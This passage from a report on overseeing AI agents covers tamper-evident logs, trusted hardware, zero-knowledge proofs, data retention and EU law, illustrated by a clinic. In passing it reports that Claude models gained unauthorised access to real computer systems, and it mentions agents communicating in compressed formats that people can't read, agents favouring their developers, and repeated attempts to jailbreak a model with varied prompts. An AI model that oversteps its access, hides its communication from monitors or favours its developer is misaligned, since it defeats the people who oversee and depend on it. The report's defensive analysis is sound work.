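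1. The clinic's software adds a different random number, called a salt, to each entry and hashes the result. This produces h₁ to h₈.
2. It hashes neighbouring codes together to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, then combines those into h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈. Hashing these two together produces a single code, the root.
3. That evening, the clinic sends the root to an outside timestamping service.
4. Months later, the regulator asks for entry 3. The clinic sends the entry, its salt and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈.
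5. The regulator hashes the entry with its salt to get h₃. It then computes h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and finally H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈). If the result matches the root from that evening, entry 3 hasn't changed.

The other seven entries stay hidden. The salt prevents the regulator from guessing them, which would otherwise be possible because entries are often predictable. If entry 4 were also a message to a patient and had no salt, the regulator could hash the same sentence with every possible patient number until a hash matched h₄. A long random salt makes the possibilities too numerous to try.

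Proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one hash to a proof. In a log of a million entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for agents, cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 KB.

The proof shows that nobody has changed the entry since the clinic sent off the root. It doesn't show that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If the software recorded a message to Maria but sent it to Martha, the false entry would pass the check. An action that the software never recorded would also go undetected, because it leaves no gap in the tree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that encrypts entries and can disclose them one by one, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026) claims that an auditor can verify completeness, but this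 can apply only to decisions that passed through its software. To find a missing message, the regulator would have to compare the clinic's log with the messaging company's.

Someone outside the clinic also has to hold the log's root hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) links each log entry to the hash of the one before, which exposes a change to any single entry. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, and only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the rewrite.

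Such logs can still allow deletion. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still confirm that a decision was made and what it was. Mandato stores only hashes of sensitive details, which the clinic can later match to its own copy. In either design, the hash of a predictable value such as a phone number needs a salt, and the clinic has to delete the salt along with the contents. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that such logs can still contain sensitive text or identifiers that link entries, so they also need access controls and time limits.

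The computation takes little time, and Agent Flight Recorder aims to spend less than a millisecond on each event. Making sure that a record survives a crash can take longer, because the software must wait for the storage system to confirm that it has saved the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) therefore treats the time for this step as a separate measurement. The clinic could wait for confirmation before a payment and skip the wait before a calendar lookup.

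### Trusted hardware

A program that reads every record could find Martha's message, which a noisy total can't. Trusted hardware, also known as a trusted execution environment, lets such a program run without letting the owner of the server read the data. At the clinic, it might work like this:

1. The clinic encrypts its log and specifies which program may process it.
2. A server loads the program into a protected area of memory, which the chip encrypts. The chip also computes a hash of the program.
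3. The chip signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
4. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it sends the decryption key.
5. The program checks every message and reports only those that went to a patient whose appointment hadn't moved.

The overseer learns about the one suspicious message, and the other records stay hidden even from the company that owns the server. But the program must limit its output, because attestation doesn't stop an approved program from printing the whole log.

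Google Research's *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a system that combines trusted hardware with differential privacy. A phone encrypts the data it uploads and specifies what processing the server may do. A language model interprets the data inside the protected environment, and only totals with added noise come out. The privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data instead of one conversation, which is an improvement on Urania. Google also published the code, so outsiders can check what the program does as well as confirm which program ran.

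The clinic would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program. Google says that administrators can't get into the protected programs on its Private AI Compute servers, and that it has hardened the machines against physical theft of data. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware, often with physical access to the machine, so the protection is not absolute. Every software update also changes the program's hash, so someone has to review and approve each new version.

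### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else about the data behind it. The anonymous credentials described earlier use such proofs to show that a clinic has a licence. A clinic could also use one to show an auditor that no payment in its log exceeded a limit, without revealing the payments.

Suppose the agent made payments of $120, $340 and $90. For each amount m, the clinic picks a random number r and publishes a commitment, C = g^m × h^r. The values g and h are public and belong to a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out one as a power of the other. The random number hides the amount, and the clinic can't later claim that C stood for a different one.

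If the auditor multiplies the three commitments, the exponents add up:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(120 + 340 + 90) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

The clinic tells the auditor that the total is $550 and reveals the sum of the random numbers. The auditor can then check the total without learning any single payment. But a dishonest clinic could hide a payment of $500 by adding a false one of −$500, so the clinic also has to prove that each amount lies between zero and the limit. This is called a range proof, and it is zero-knowledge because it reveals nothing else about the amount.

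Once the clinic has sent a log's Merkle root to an outside party, it could prove more complicated statements about the log, such as that every message went to the number on the right patient's record. Someone first has to translate the rule into arithmetic. Checking a proof is usually quick, but creating one can take many times as much computation as checking the rule directly. That may be acceptable for a monthly audit of payments, but much less so for a live check on every action. The technique also works poorly for vague questions. "Was this message misleading?" is hard to turn into arithmetic, and proving that a large language model judged it correctly would require proving billions of calculations.

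The auditor doesn't have to trust the clinic's calculations, but does have to trust its records. A proof that every recorded payment was below the limit doesn't cover a payment that the agent never recorded.

### Records that take two parties to open

Sometimes nobody can write the question down in advance, so a person has to read the record. The clinic can encrypt its full traces so that no single person can open them. The simplest way is to split the key into two shares, one for the practice manager and one for an outside auditor. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key.

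If either of them loses a share, the records are lost for good. Shamir's secret sharing avoids this by making, for example, any two of three shares enough. To share the secret number 7, the clinic could choose the line y = 7 + 3x and work modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The practice manager gets the point (1, 10), the auditor gets (2, 2) and a patients' representative gets (3, 5). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, which is the value of y when x is 0. A single point reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through it. Real keys use much larger numbers.

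If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share, the clinic has a 9.8% chance of losing its records when it needs both of two shares. Requiring any two of three shares lowers that chance to 0.7%, but three pairs of holders could then collude instead of one.

Someone who opens a record can read all of it, so the clinic should use a separate key for each task. Investigating Martha's message would then leave other patients' records closed. The holders should also combine their shares on a computer that deletes the key afterwards, because anyone who kept the key could reopen the record alone. None of this helps if the clinic's software has already saved an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

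The computation is negligible, but finding two people takes time. The delay hardly matters for a complaint about last month's appointments, but it could matter a great deal if the agent is sending out patient records while the auditor is asleep. The clinic can stop the agent without opening its records, so stopping it should never require the second person. Staff might also want an emergency key that lets one person find out which patients are affected. But software can't reliably distinguish a real emergency from a claimed one, so whoever holds that key can read the records at any time.

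## Who may keep an agent's records, and for how long?

Splitting a key between the practice manager and an auditor controls who can open the clinic's records, but somebody still has to store them. Whoever does can lose the records, search them later for a new purpose, or be ordered by a court to hand them over.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* states that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for putting things right. It also warns that another company may control the logs an overseer needs. Five parties could keep records of the clinic's agent, but each meets only some of these requirements.

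| Record keeper | What it can see | What it could misuse | Can it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Text going into and out of the model, for all its customers | Business secrets, patients' data and customers' dependence on the service | Yes, by blocking a request or suspending an account |
| Operator | Its own agent's trace and its own patient records | Its power to watch staff or lose embarrassing evidence | Yes, if someone is watching |
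| User | Her requests and the replies, or everything if the agent runs on her machine | The chance to delete evidence against herself | Only in tasks she is following |
| Online service | The requests it receives | Profiles of patients, or of a competitor's agents | It can refuse a request, but may not know that anything is wrong |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the others hand over | Confidential records from many clients | Rarely, because audits usually come afterwards |

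The provider can spot an attack that moves from one customer to the next, which no single customer could. But it doesn't know the clinic's patients, so it can't tell that Martha Lindqvist received Maria's message. The clinic can tell, and it can stop the agent and apologise. However, the clinic also has the most to gain if the record is lost. It makes sense for the clinic to keep the text and for an outsider to hold a hash of the log, which would reveal any later edits to the log.

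### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Providers have their own reasons to keep records. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps abuse-detection logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have zero data retention instead.

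Anthropic offers zero data retention too, but in June 2026 it withdrew the option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and their successors. Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or has a legal duty to keep them.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A counter of refused requests could catch the crudest version of this without storing any text. It wouldn't catch ten accounts that each ask for a harmless-looking part of a cyberattack, so Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping some content.

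Customers still disliked the change. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which didn't follow, agreed about the need for context over time but said it could detect risks without access to customers' sensitive data.

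OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer stores the text and OpenAI's software looks for suspicious patterns across related interactions. If the software finds one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of problem and its severity.

In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and released an early version in late November. Customers still have to keep the text for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud account. Metz reports that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored text for 15 minutes. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention until they can move to the new system.

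| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read it after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | OpenAI's software, and its staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, if its software flags the text | OpenAI's reviewers |
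| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer |

OpenAI can move a customer from zero data retention to Private Retention for particular models by giving written notice. It can also impose Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under every arrangement, it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

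A clinic could also lose zero data retention by accident. OpenAI's agents interface isn't eligible for it, and data needed to continue a task stays stored until the customer deletes it. OpenAI's more general Responses interface is eligible, but the clinic's own software then has to store the conversation, as Codex does. Any outside tool the agent uses has its own retention policy.

Whoever holds the text also has to investigate the alerts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says zero data retention only moves this work from the provider to the customer. A large bank has a security team to do it, but the clinic's practice manager may not know what to do with an alert about a "suspicious pattern of credential use".

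Gogia thinks such systems are technically feasible but hard to verify. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals among the open problems with these designs. If OpenAI suspended the clinic's account over a false alarm, the clinic might have to show OpenAI the patients' messages to get the account back.

These systems also protect the customer better than they protect the patient. If the clinic had zero data retention and kept only a log of tool calls, nobody would have a full transcript of Maria's messages. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the clinic's cloud account would hold a transcript for 30 days, which is better for Maria than a copy at Anthropic but worse than no copy.

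Consumers get much less protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says that zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which relays a report by 404 Media, says that outside contractors read and rate some consumers' conversations. OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but admits that the software misses some. Users can opt out, but only for new conversations, while business accounts are opted out by default. More strangers might therefore read the receptionist's questions about her back pain if she asks them from her own account than if she uses the clinic's.

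### Agents on the user's own machine

The clinic could avoid all these terms by running a downloadable model on its own computers. No provider would receive patients' messages, so none could leak them or hand them to a court. This is true only if the model itself runs locally. Many people run an agent's control software on their own machine but connect it to a provider's model, so the provider still receives the text.

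If the clinic uses a fully local agent, no outside provider can compare its activity with attacks on other customers or suspend the agent if a thief takes control of it. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in the model, its developer can publish a new version but can't withdraw the old one. The clinic also has to create its own logs, and anyone with administrator access can turn them off.

Some outsiders can still see part of what a local agent does. The messaging company sees the agent's messages, and the bank sees its payments. If the clinic rents a server for the agent, the cloud company knows who pays for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, or "compute providers", could help oversee large deployments of agents that no AI company runs.

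This has some appeal because only a few companies rent out AI chips on a large scale, and they already know their customers' billing details and can shut a server down. These companies would be most useful against large groups of agents. If one server could run 50 agents, a group of 1,200 would need 24 servers, which a cloud company would notice. The clinic's single agent would use 2% of one server and could run just as well on a computer at the clinic.

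To a cloud company, a busy server looks much the same whether its agents are booking appointments or attacking a hospital. To tell the difference, the company would have to inspect what its customers do, including the many who don't use AI agents. Encryption and trusted hardware exist partly to prevent this. Strict rules in one country could also push malicious customers to cloud companies elsewhere, leaving ordinary customers such as clinics under surveillance.

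Cloud companies should probably verify who rents large amounts of computing power, keep billing records, and act on evidence of an attack, none of which requires them to read patients' messages. Some are already doing more than this for agents that use Claude. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a public beta in which cloud companies run the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent service.

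### Does central visibility concentrate power?

If most people and businesses delegate their work to agents from a few companies, those companies could learn what their customers plan to buy, whom they plan to hire and which illnesses they have. The companies could also cut off customers who depend on them. Chan and colleagues warn that one company's agents might provide both financial and legal services, which separate regulators normally oversee. They add that agents could subtly favour their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products.

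Governments could gain power from central records too. A government that wanted to find everyone who had asked an agent about abortion or a protest would need records from only a few companies, rather than from millions of people. A database built to catch cybercriminals would work just as well for this search, and a future government could use it that way even if the present one wouldn't.

Although the provider has to process the text to run the model, deleting it afterwards makes a large difference. A provider that keeps an archive can search it later for anything, including things it did not consider suspicious when it processed the text.

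Records also let outsiders hold powerful companies to account. METR could describe what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. This is a good reason for companies to keep records of their own agents, but it doesn't justify a central archive of what their customers do, so the two kinds of records need separate rules.

If customers hold the records, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have an archive to search or hand over. But each company still decides what its software looks for and when to suspend a customer. A company could start looking for conduct that is merely inconvenient to it, and customers would struggle to find out. Publishing the alert categories and the number of suspensions, and letting an outside body hear appeals, would limit this power without requiring anyone to store more text.

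Running agents locally would spread power more widely, including to people who want to misuse them. That risk is worth accepting for an agent that handles the clinic's appointments, but not for a model that can break into banks.

### What outside evaluators can read

Outside evaluators mostly read only what companies let them read. METR read transcripts at OpenAI, while the researchers in Anthropic's pilot saw only categories and totals. Anthropic is planning an independent review with METR of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to a notice linked from its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

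Voluntary access is better than none, and it can be quick. But a company that chooses the evaluator, the dates and the questions can leave out whatever would embarrass it most. The evaluator also has a reason to soften its criticism, because it will want to be given access again.

Leaving records with customers will make some investigations harder. If an agent misbehaved at 100 companies, the provider would have 100 alerts and no transcripts, and an evaluator would need each company's permission to read the records. Some companies would refuse because the records contain patients' or clients' data, and those might be the most serious cases. Contracts could require customers to preserve the relevant records after a severe alert and let an approved evaluator examine them on the customer's premises, with names replaced by codes.

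Regulators have firmer rights under the EU's AI Act, which lets them demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider, to the extent the provider controls them. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. Neither power gives a group such as METR a right to see records on its own initiative.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's main rules on logs and human oversight cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. They also include AI in some products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body, such as many medical devices.

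The rules don't apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For high-risk systems, four articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a system that can automatically record events. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
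- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They have to be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 gives deployers (here, operators) the same minimum period for the logs they control. It also requires them to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act.

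The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to any agent that processes personal data, however low its risk. An organisation must state why it needs the data, use no more than that purpose requires, and delete it when the purpose ends. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The law protects health data more strictly.

An agent that only moves appointments probably isn't high-risk, so a clinic in the EU could set its own retention period under the GDPR. If the clinic also had the agent read messages from patients with chest pain and decide who needs emergency care first, the agent would probably become high-risk. The AI Act could also treat the clinic as the provider, because it had changed the purpose of an ordinary office product. The clinic would then have to build the logging as well as keep the logs.

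The clinic could still satisfy both laws in most respects. None of the four articles requires it to keep a full transcript.

| Question | AI Act | GDPR | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the log contain? | Events that help people spot risks and monitor the system | Only the personal data this purpose requires | Record the time, a patient code, the urgency level, the software version and any change by a nurse, with a link to the message in the patient's file |
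| How long should it last? | At least six months | No longer than necessary | Delete routine entries after six months and keep those under investigation |
| Who may read it? | Trained people with the authority to act | People who need it for their work | Let the nurse see current cases and the practice manager open old ones |
| Can a patient get a copy? | No general right to the logs | Usually within a month | Give the patient her own entries without other patients' details |
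| Can a patient have it deleted? | Not while the clinic has a duty to keep it | Yes, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims | Explain why the entry has to stay and when it will go |

If the nurse stops the agent, the messages should go to an ordinary inbox that somebody is watching. A patient with chest pain would not be safe if her message waited for the agent to restart.

The 30-day store for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards wouldn't meet the six-month minimum on its own. The clinic needs to keep the short log above for at least six months, but it should delete the transcripts sooner because they contain much more about the patients.

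### Where the law remains unclear

On deletion, each law makes an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law requires otherwise, and the GDPR's right to deletion doesn't apply where there is a legal duty to keep the data. The sensible reading is that the clinic must keep a minimal log for six months but can't use that requirement to justify keeping everything. A court could still decide differently.

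Neither law specifies how long is long enough. Six months would have been enough for the Medicare breach, but not for a double payment that an accountant finds after a year. As *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes, the EU's revised product liability rules can also treat software as a product, so a clinic or its supplier may need evidence years later. The longer the clinic keeps a log for possible lawsuits, the harder it is to argue that keeping a particular patient's data is necessary.

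The provider's legal role is unclear too. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) describes OpenAI as a "processor", a company that handles data on its customer's behalf, and includes safety monitoring among the purposes. But under the GDPR, a company that decides for itself why it needs personal data is a "controller" and needs its own legal basis. A provider that insists on keeping patients' messages to catch attackers looks rather like a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor. Storing the records with the customer reduces this problem, though the provider still decides what its software looks for.

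Maria's right to information could also conflict with Martha's privacy. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Pankki S, a Finnish bank, that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not which employees did. In another case that year, the court ruled that people can generally learn who received their data. Those rulings would help Maria find out that the agent had sent her message to the wrong person. They don't clearly settle whether the clinic has to tell her that the person was Martha, another patient.

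The clinic could face further duties if it used the log to judge its staff. The AI Act lists AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so software that scored the receptionist on how carefully she approved messages might need its own logs and human oversight.

### What data protection authorities have said about agents

Data protection authorities have begun to address agents. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, which presents its early thinking and isn't formal guidance. The report warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly, so that it can handle whatever comes up, and give it more personal data than it needs. It also says that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data.

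For the clinic, "office administration" would be too broad a purpose. If the purpose were "moving appointments and telling the affected patients", the practice manager could work out which records the agent needs and see when a new task, such as sorting patients by urgency, requires a fresh assessment.

In February, Spain's authority, the AEPD, published longer guidance that emphasizes what agents retain between tasks. The Dutch authority warned the same month against using OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems with sensitive data. Running such an agent on the clinic's own computer would therefore not make it safe for patient records.

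### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can override a company's promise to delete records. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and later argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might delete the evidence. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them, but now had to keep them indefinitely.

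The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who had no part in the dispute. One user asked to join the case to object, and the judge refused. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still had to keep the chats it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

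The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. If those customers had held the text themselves, as the newer systems require, a court could have ordered them to keep it, but they would at least have known about the order and been able to challenge it.

The GDPR doesn't fully protect European users from a US court order to keep their data. It allows a company to keep data that it needs for legal claims, though an American court order doesn't count as a legal duty under EU law. A US court could therefore forbid OpenAI from deleting data that a European regulator demands it delete. The clinic should tell Maria when it plans to delete her records and that a court could make it keep them longer.

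## How should designers choose when these goals conflict?

The practice manager, the patients and the provider want different things, but the clinic has to pick one arrangement. It can first set a minimum standard for each goal, such as the longest time a faulty agent may keep running, and reject any design that fails one. Next, it can discard any design that is worse than another on some goal and better on none. Finally, it can choose from the remaining designs and record what it is giving up and who loses as a result.

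Qi and colleagues recommend a similar order for deciding whether to release an agent. They set hard limits on catastrophes and broken rules, add a minimum for the quality of records, and only then try to improve speed, cost and task completion. For safety-critical work, their rule of thumb is that fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test runs should include a catastrophe. To be 95% confident of that, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without one, since a system with a 0.1% catastrophe rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A small clinic can't run that many tests alone and would have to rely on its vendor's. Legal duties, such as keeping a high-risk system's logs for six months, also belong among the minimums because the clinic can't give them up to meet other goals.

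The second step can remove an apparent conflict between privacy and investigation. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied faults including one much like the Lindqvist case, in which an agent returns the wrong customer's records. They ran small data-processing tasks with invented customers 240 times, planted a fault in 210 of the runs, and prepared each trace for sharing in 15 ways. One program tried to repair the fault using only the shared trace, while another searched it for the customer's identity.

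| What the repair program receives | Correct output, out of 210 faulty runs | Customer's identity exposed, out of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 240 |
| Trace with recognisable identifiers blanked out | 140 | 163 |
| Trace without the identity fields | 140 | 226 |
| Technical measurements only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 |

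A comparison fact is a statement such as "none of these records belongs to the requested customer". Comparison facts and pseudonyms both beat ordinary redaction on these two goals, so an engineer choosing among these options has no reason to use ordinary redaction. Blanking out identifiers even made the customer easier to single out (225 runs, compared with 65 for the raw trace), because it removed other customers' details but left an encoded email address behind.

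The zeros are limited evidence of privacy because the researchers designed the pseudonyms for the same identifier formats that the search program checked for. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the 15 versions the attacker received. When the researchers removed some of the counts from the comparison facts, this attack stopped working and the original program still made all its repairs.

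### Four designs for the clinic

Suppose that the clinic's agent only moves appointments and tells patients about the changes. The clinic is considering four designs:

- Provider logs: the provider stores all inputs and outputs for 30 days and watches for abuse.
- Live checks: software checks each action as it happens, and the provider stores nothing. The clinic keeps a log of tool calls, with codes in place of most patients' names.
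- Narrow permissions: the agent can use only the calendar and a message template, and the receptionist approves every message. The clinic keeps a very short log, and the provider stores nothing.
- Local agent: the agent and its model run on the clinic's own computer, which keeps a full history for a week. Nobody outside the clinic monitors it.

Every number in this table is invented to illustrate the method.

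| Illustrative figures only | Provider logs | Live checks | Narrow permissions | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to stop a faulty run | 20 | 2 | 1 | 240 |
| Mistakes the clinic can reconstruct, out of 100 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 70 |
| People identifiable from stored records | 1,500 | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| Harm if a thief copies the records | $300,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| Monthly cost, including staff time | $500 | $800 | $1,100 | $900 |
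| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 95 | 92 | 75 | 85 |

The harm figures assume $200 for each person whose full text a thief obtains, and $100 for each person identifiable from a shorter log.

Wrong appointments are usually easy to correct, so the clinic sets fairly loose minimums. It must be able to stop the agent within a working day and reconstruct at least half of its mistakes. The agent must complete at least 70 out of 100 tasks, and a theft of its records must not cause more than $100,000 of harm. Provider logs don't meet the last requirement, so the clinic discards them. It also discards the local agent, because live checks do better on all six goals.

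That leaves live checks and narrow permissions. With live checks, the agent completes 17 more tasks out of 100, the clinic can reconstruct 25 more mistakes, and the monthly cost is $300 lower. With narrow permissions, the clinic can stop the agent a minute sooner and exposes 150 fewer people. Live checks seem the better choice for appointments, partly because patients also benefit when the clinic can find out what went wrong. But the clinic should record that it accepted more patient exposure to reduce staff work.

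The result depends on the guesses and on which goals the clinic includes. If the local agent cost $700 a month instead of $900, live checks would no longer beat it on every goal. The same would happen if the clinic added a seventh goal, minimizing the number of people whose text reaches an outside company. With live checks, the provider still processes everyone's text, even though it stores none. A clinic whose patients could face prosecution for their treatment might consider this goal the most important, so it should ask patients which goals to include before comparing designs.

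### What a single score hides

The clinic could avoid this discussion by converting everything into money and adding it up. If each set of records has a 1% chance of being stolen per year, the average loss from theft is $250 a month with provider logs ($300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 12) and about $17 a month with live checks.

| Illustrative monthly figures | Clinic pays | Patients' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
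| Provider logs | $500 | $250 | $750 |
| Live checks | $800 | $17 | $817 |

Provider logs come out $67 ahead overall, but that total combines a $300 saving for the clinic with a $233 loss for its patients, who didn't choose the agent and probably won't receive any of the savings. The average also doesn't show that a theft would harm 1,500 people at once.

A weighted score can also exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose one design scores 10 for privacy and 0 for completed tasks, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. None of them beats another on both goals. If privacy has weight *w* and tasks have weight 1 − *w*, the weighted scores are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the third design loses whatever weights the clinic chooses.

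Researchers who test permission systems face a similar problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports the share of excessive actions that a system blocks and the share of necessary actions that it completes. It keeps the two measures separate because a system could block more excessive actions just by blocking more of everything.

### When the agent can pay invoices or change prescriptions

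Paying invoices requires stricter minimums. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that an agent could send money to the wrong account and that people might not notice a mistake for hours or days. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for irreversible actions. The clinic might therefore require a check before the agent sends any payment, and records good enough to reconstruct 80 out of 100 mistakes.

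None of the four designs meets all of the clinic's minimums. Live checks take two minutes to stop a faulty run, by which time a payment has gone through, and narrow permissions leave too few records. The clinic should combine designs rather than lower its minimums. It could keep live checks for appointments and give the agent a separate permission to pay suppliers already on the clinic's list, up to a daily limit. The practice manager would approve larger payments and any new or changed account.

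The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends spending limits of this kind and a register that lists each consequential action, whether it is reversible, and who must approve it. The payment log would need the invoice number, amount, account and approver. Most of that information concerns suppliers, so the clinic could keep the log until after the accountant's yearly review without exposing information about many patients.

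*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and advises requiring approval for every irreversible action, including every email and purchase. If the clinic sends 1,200 messages and pays 60 invoices a month, approving them at 20 seconds each would take seven hours a month. The receptionist would probably stop reading them carefully, as the testers did with permission prompts. If ten payments a month go to new or changed accounts, the practice manager could spend five minutes on each, enough to phone the supplier, and finish in 50 minutes.

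Changing a prescription can injure a patient before anyone notices, so the agent should only draft the change for a doctor to approve. The receptionist shouldn't approve it because she can't judge a dose, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists relevant expertise among the conditions for effective oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) adds that organisations should assign oversight only to people with enough time and training.

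Even an expert can check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but these checks didn't produce the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The clinic's approval screen should therefore show the old and new doses side by side, along with the patient's allergies and other medicines.

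Software can also catch some mistakes before the doctor sees them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a flight-booking tool that originally needed only a ticket number for cancellations. The researchers made it require a customer number as well, so the software could check who owned the ticket. They made similar additions to six of the eight tools in a medical test. A prescription tool that required the patient's number could catch a draft that confused Maria and Martha Lindqvist.

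Prescriptions also need a fuller record, with the original request, both doses and the doctor's approval. The clinic can keep it in the patient's file, which her doctors can already access. Since the agent no longer completes any of these tasks alone, the clinic should measure how much time the agent saves the doctor. If checking a draft takes as long as writing a prescription, the clinic is better off without the agent.

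### Monitor, constrain or collect less?

The argument for heavy monitoring is that nobody can predict every failure. Srikumar and Nguyen make this argument in reply to critics who would rather limit agents than watch them. An agent can reveal protected information by combining steps that are each permitted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a new restriction might push the agent towards a route nobody had considered.

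A live monitor has to recognise a failure, which is difficult if nobody predicted it. People may not do much better, since they are more likely to accept an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Monitoring may also get harder, because agents might work more efficiently by communicating in compressed formats that people can't read (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

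Unpredictable failures are therefore a better argument for keeping records than for watching everything live, as the Medicare breach showed.

Supporters of constraint would rather prevent the harm. If an agent can't open diagnoses, nobody has to watch what it does with them. But the limits are hard to write. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds weaknesses in every approach: attackers can adapt to models that screen an agent's actions, systems such as CaMeL are inflexible, and fixed rules require very exact policies. CaMeL's lower completion rate shows that strict separation can keep agents from finishing tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) warns that overly aggressive checks can reduce task completion without making the system much more trustworthy.

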